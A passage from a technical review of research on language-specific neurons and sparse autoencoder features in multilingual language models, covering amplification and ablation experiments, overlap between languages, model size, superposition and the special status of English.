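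If that's right, the model has fairly separate early and late layers for each language and shared layers in between, which is a limited kind of modularity. But the first and last layers are also closest to the vocabulary, where languages differ most obviously. A neuron in the second layer that detects the word "les" would count as French without contributing anything to grammar or meaning. The neurons clustered at the ends may therefore reflect the handling of words rather than language ability as a whole.

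Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified the LAPE neurons of one layer at a time in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Averaged over languages, LSS was highest at layer 19 and lowest at layer 10. Most layers from the 15th to just before the last worked well, and the first few worked fairly well. In the middle layers, scores often fell to zero for most languages. Turkish was an exception, with its lowest score at layer 18.

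Those zeros are suspicious because LSS counts "no change" as a failure, so a layer with no LAPE neurons for a language scores zero automatically. A small disturbance unrelated to language would raise the target answer on roughly half of the questions. Gemma 2 2B has only 204 French LAPE neurons, so some of its middle layers may well have none, and the low score at layer 10 might mean only that the rule selected few neurons there. Comparing what the layers do would require amplifying the same number of neurons in each, with pushes of equal length relative to the residual stream.

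### Which languages share neurons

LAPE sets overlap most between languages with obvious similarities. In SeaLLMs-v3 7B, Rahmanisa and colleagues found a strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay, which are mutually intelligible. Chinese and Japanese share neurons, as do French, Italian and Portuguese, and Haitian Creole shares some with French. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons they identified in Llama 2 are the same.

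The neurons for Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili also overlap, which is harder to explain by language family or region. All three languages have little training data and use the Latin alphabet. Their neurons may respond to unfamiliar text that the model has to split into many short tokens, rather than to any one language. This would fit with Qwen2.5-0.5B labelling its output as Yoruba when Swahili or Haitian Creole neurons were amplified.

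Other counts of shared neurons don't follow language families. In XGLM-564M, Kojima and colleagues selected 2,000 neurons per language, and every pair of languages shared fewer than 5% of them. French and Chinese shared the most, with 93 neurons, compared with 57 for French and Spanish and 27 for Chinese and Japanese. Two random sets would share about 18. The French and Chinese sets may overlap partly because each includes both neurons that are more active on its language and neurons that are less active on it. A neuron with high activation on French and low activation on Chinese would be in both sets, even though it responds to the two languages in opposite ways.

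Wang and colleagues likewise found that German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers of BLOOMZ-7B when the model named capital cities. On XNLI, German shared more with Russian than with French. These comparisons cover a much broader group of neurons than LAPE selects. How closely two languages are related may matter for neurons that track vocabulary and much less for those that help produce an answer.

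### Whether a neuron keeps its type

A module should contain much the same components from one sentence to the next. When Wang and colleagues grouped neurons by how many languages activated them, almost no neuron stayed in the same group across all test items. Even among neurons off in every language, fewer than 10% stayed off throughout the test on capital cities. The sizes of the groups also varied by task. The capital cities test had more neurons active in only one or a few languages, while the other tasks had far more active in every language.

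Such a strict definition would make neurons' types unstable even if their preferences never changed, so this instability may not be evidence against language-specific neurons. The French neuron from the earlier example is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in any other language. If activity in the ten languages is independent, it will be active only in French on 0.60 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 50% of items and in no language at all on another 33%. Its type would therefore keep changing, even though its preference for French is strong and constant.

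The finding therefore rules out neurons that act as fixed switches for a language, but not neurons with a stable statistical preference. The labels also depend on how many languages are compared. When Wang and colleagues compared nine languages instead of three, the share of neurons active in some but not all of them rose noticeably. Part of that rise follows from the definition, because a neuron active in all three original languages no longer counts as active in all languages if it is inactive in any of the six added ones.

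### Does size make models more or less localised?

Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that language neurons are more localised in small models, while Tang and colleagues report that neurons in larger models are more often tied to a single language. Both claims rest on indirect evidence, and they aren't strict opposites because the first concerns locality and the second is closer to modularity.

One argument for greater locality in small models is that they benefited more consistently from amplification in translation. To test this, the table compares models within each family, using prompts that name the output language. It also includes two other comparisons. Each cell gives the smaller model first.

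| Family | French LAPE neurons | Languages with a BLEU gain, out of 16 | XCOPA change from amplifying other languages' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 220, 109 | 11, 4 | −1.69, −5.98 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 | 897, 343 | 5, 4 | −3.18, −5.49 |
| Gemma 2 | 204, 42 | 2, 4 | −1.43, −2.24 |

Only Qwen2.5 clearly fits the claim, and the smaller Qwen model's gains are all half a point or less. When the prompt doesn't name the language, the larger model improves in more languages than the smaller one in two of the three model families.

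The other argument is that perplexity rose more in the smaller models, but Rahmanisa and colleagues also changed a larger share of the feed-forward neurons in those models. The French set makes up about 0.19% of these neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.02% in Qwen2.5-7B.

If "localised" means that a language depends on fewer neurons, the counts suggest the opposite, because the larger model has fewer LAPE neurons in 53 of the 54 combinations of family and language. The counts are hard to compare across models, though, because both LAPE cut-offs depend on how activations are distributed in each model. At least one count is also puzzling. Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 116,700 feed-forward neurons, so a strict 1% cut would leave about 1,170 for all languages together, but the list for Quechua alone contains 1,426.

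The claim about larger models also has weak points. Tang and colleagues base it on how damage spreads between languages and don't report how many neurons languages share at each model size. In their largest model, the sets for single languages add up to 1.5 times the number of distinct neurons, so up to half of the neurons could belong to more than one language. On XCOPA, amplifying another language's neurons did more harm in the larger model of every family, which also counts against the claim. However, smaller models score closer to chance on that test, so their scores have less room to fall.

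Wang and colleagues compared four sizes of BLOOMZ, from 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, and found no clear trend in how many neurons were shared. It is still unclear whether language becomes more or less localised as models grow. To find out, researchers would need to test one family of models trained on the same data, using one fixed threshold for specificity and pushes of equal relative length.

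### Is the neuron the right unit?

So far we have assumed that neurons are the right units to study. Nothing in training forces a neuron to have a single meaning, and many are polysemantic, that is, they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active on both French text and chemical formulas, so amplifying it to get more French would also disturb how the model handles chemistry.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is spread over many neurons and the features share them. For example, a plane can hold three feature directions 120° apart. The cosine between any two is −0.5, so each feature interferes with the others, but if only one is present at a time, the strongest reading still identifies it. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that interfere much less.

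A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features from a vector x inside the model:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z contains one activation per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training keeps x̂ close to x with only a few entries of z above zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature.

A feature's direction normally combines the outputs of many neurons. Language could therefore depend on a few features and still involve thousands of neurons, so evidence for locality in features is not evidence for locality in neurons.

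### Comparing features with neurons

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted LAPE to sparse autoencoder features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They used autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer of Llama 3.2 1B, at most 32 of which are active on any token. They kept features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the sample texts in one language, as long as no other language reached half of that activation probability. Only 540 of about two million features qualified for one of the 15 languages. Most of these were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

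The researchers then added or subtracted each language's features, scaled to 20% of their highest activation. Subtracting them raised perplexity mainly in the target language. Doing the same with LAPE neurons had weaker effects that spread more to other languages. Features seem to come closer than neurons to a double dissociation.

The comparison isn't quite fair to neurons. Using the same scaling factor doesn't guarantee shifts of equal size, and LAPE doesn't require the second-highest language to stay below half of the highest. Applying that requirement to neurons would show how much of the advantage comes from the stricter selection.

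Adding features was less selective than subtracting them. It had little effect on the target language but could seriously disrupt the others, much as cross-intervention does with neurons. If that harm came mainly from neurons being polysemantic, features should have avoided most of it, because they are purer units. The more likely cause is that the features of an absent language have to change more. As with neurons, stronger interventions also produced more text in the target language but made the output less coherent.

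Features that every one of the 15 languages shared behaved differently. Adding and subtracting them had similar effects on perplexity.

To further check specificity, Andrylie and colleagues guessed the language of a text by counting how many of each language's features were active. In Llama 3.2 1B, this was nearly as accurate as fastText, while counting LAPE neurons worked poorly. But in Gemma 2, features and neurons worked about equally well overall, so the advantage of features depends on the model.

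Some of the features also respond to things other than the language they are labeled with. One "Turkish" feature responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one activates strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. Two "Korean" features respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, so they may track a topic that is common in Korean texts.

### Filtering out features that respond to anything

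Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, tried a different way to isolate language-specific features that bears directly on the always-active rule. They ran 100 sentences in a language through Llama 3.1 8B and kept the features that were active on every sentence. They then did the same with sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Nearly all the features they had kept were also active on every random sequence, and removing those left fewer than five features per language.

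The step before filtering is almost the same as the always-active rule, but it applies to features in the residual stream instead of neurons. If neurons behave the same way, most neurons in an always-active French set would respond to any input, including nonsense. Nobody has run this check on the neurons that Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified.

Wong and colleagues also steered the model with and without the filter. They built a vector from the most active of the remaining features, scaled it to a standard length and multiplied it by a tuned strength. Without the filter, the share of output in the target language fell to about an eighteenth, even after they retuned the settings. BLEU on the outputs that were in the target language fell by half.

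Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing specific and always-active components without the problem of set size. Each vector was applied at its best strength, so a larger push can't explain why the unfiltered one steered so badly. The result supports the view that specificity matters for choosing the language. It is weaker evidence about the collapse in text quality, because the unfiltered vector produced so few usable outputs to score.

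To test whether the filtered features matter, the researchers removed them from the residual stream:

x′ = x − (d · x)d

Removing the two main features of a language in one layer clearly worsened predictions in that language and hardly changed those in other languages. The effect was generally larger in later layers. For languages such as German and Portuguese, this is a strict double dissociation, which was almost never found with the LAPE neurons in Llama 2.

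That is the best evidence for separable parts so far, but it may be more about how the model identifies a language than about its ability in that language. A model that has lost the signal "this text is German" will predict German words less well even if its knowledge of German grammar is intact. Sparsity also isn't essential for steering. On translation prompts that did not specify the language, the filtered features scored 21.8 on average on a combined measure of language and BLEU, while a plain mean-difference vector, which involves no feature selection, scored 20.5.

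### Random features as a control

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) include a random control in *Neural FOXP2*, a method for making Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. They choose autoencoder features that are more active in the target language and raise the probability of its words when increased. They find the main directions in which these features change between English and the target language, then shift the features along those directions in a limited range of layers while weakening their typical activity on prompts that name no language. The scores below combine the probability of Hindi words with a language classifier's output on the first few tokens.

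| Edit | Change in Hindi default score | Change in task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for Hindi | +0.28 | −0.06 |
| Random features, same number | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Selected features, outside the chosen layers | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Full method | +0.68 | −0.01 |

Amplifying random features barely changes the output language, which supports locality. But this control probably matches only the number of features, not the size of the edit. The method changes each feature according to how much it differs between English and Hindi, and that difference will usually be small for a random feature. This may also be why the random edit did so little harm to task performance.

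The Hindi edit hardly raised the Spanish score, with a leakage of 0.03. The results table doesn't include the reverse test, whether a Spanish edit raises the Hindi score, so the evidence covers only half of a double dissociation. The paper also says that the method "is expected to" improve its two measures of language choice, so it is hard to tell how much of the table comes from completed runs. These numbers need to be replicated before they can count as strong evidence.

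### The exceptional case of English

English fits the idea of separable parts worst. It has the fewest LAPE neurons in each of the six models that Rahmanisa and colleagues tested. When Wong and colleagues removed English features, predictions hardly changed in most layers. Andrylie and colleagues found that steering with English features affected perplexity differently from steering with those of other languages. Both teams point to the dominance of English in the training data as an explanation. Wong and colleagues suggest that this dominance has tied English to general concepts and spread it over many features.

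In related work, Tang and colleagues shifted each language's sentence vectors by the average difference between that language and a target language, then measured how closely the vectors for translations of the same text matched. In Llama 2, they matched best when the target was English. In BLOOM, whose training data is more balanced, several languages worked well as targets. A language may therefore look like a separate part of the model mainly when the model doesn't organise everything else around it.

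### Units for language in general

All of these studies concern what distinguishes one language from another. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) study language more broadly. According to Wong and colleagues, the method compares sentences with strings of non-words to find units in the residual stream that are selective for natural language in general.

The same contrast would help sort the always-active neurons. Some probably respond to any sequence of tokens, others to any real sentence, and a few mainly to French. Testing the neurons on random tokens and non-words would separate these groups. Amplifying each group with changes of equal norm would then show which group ruins a translation.
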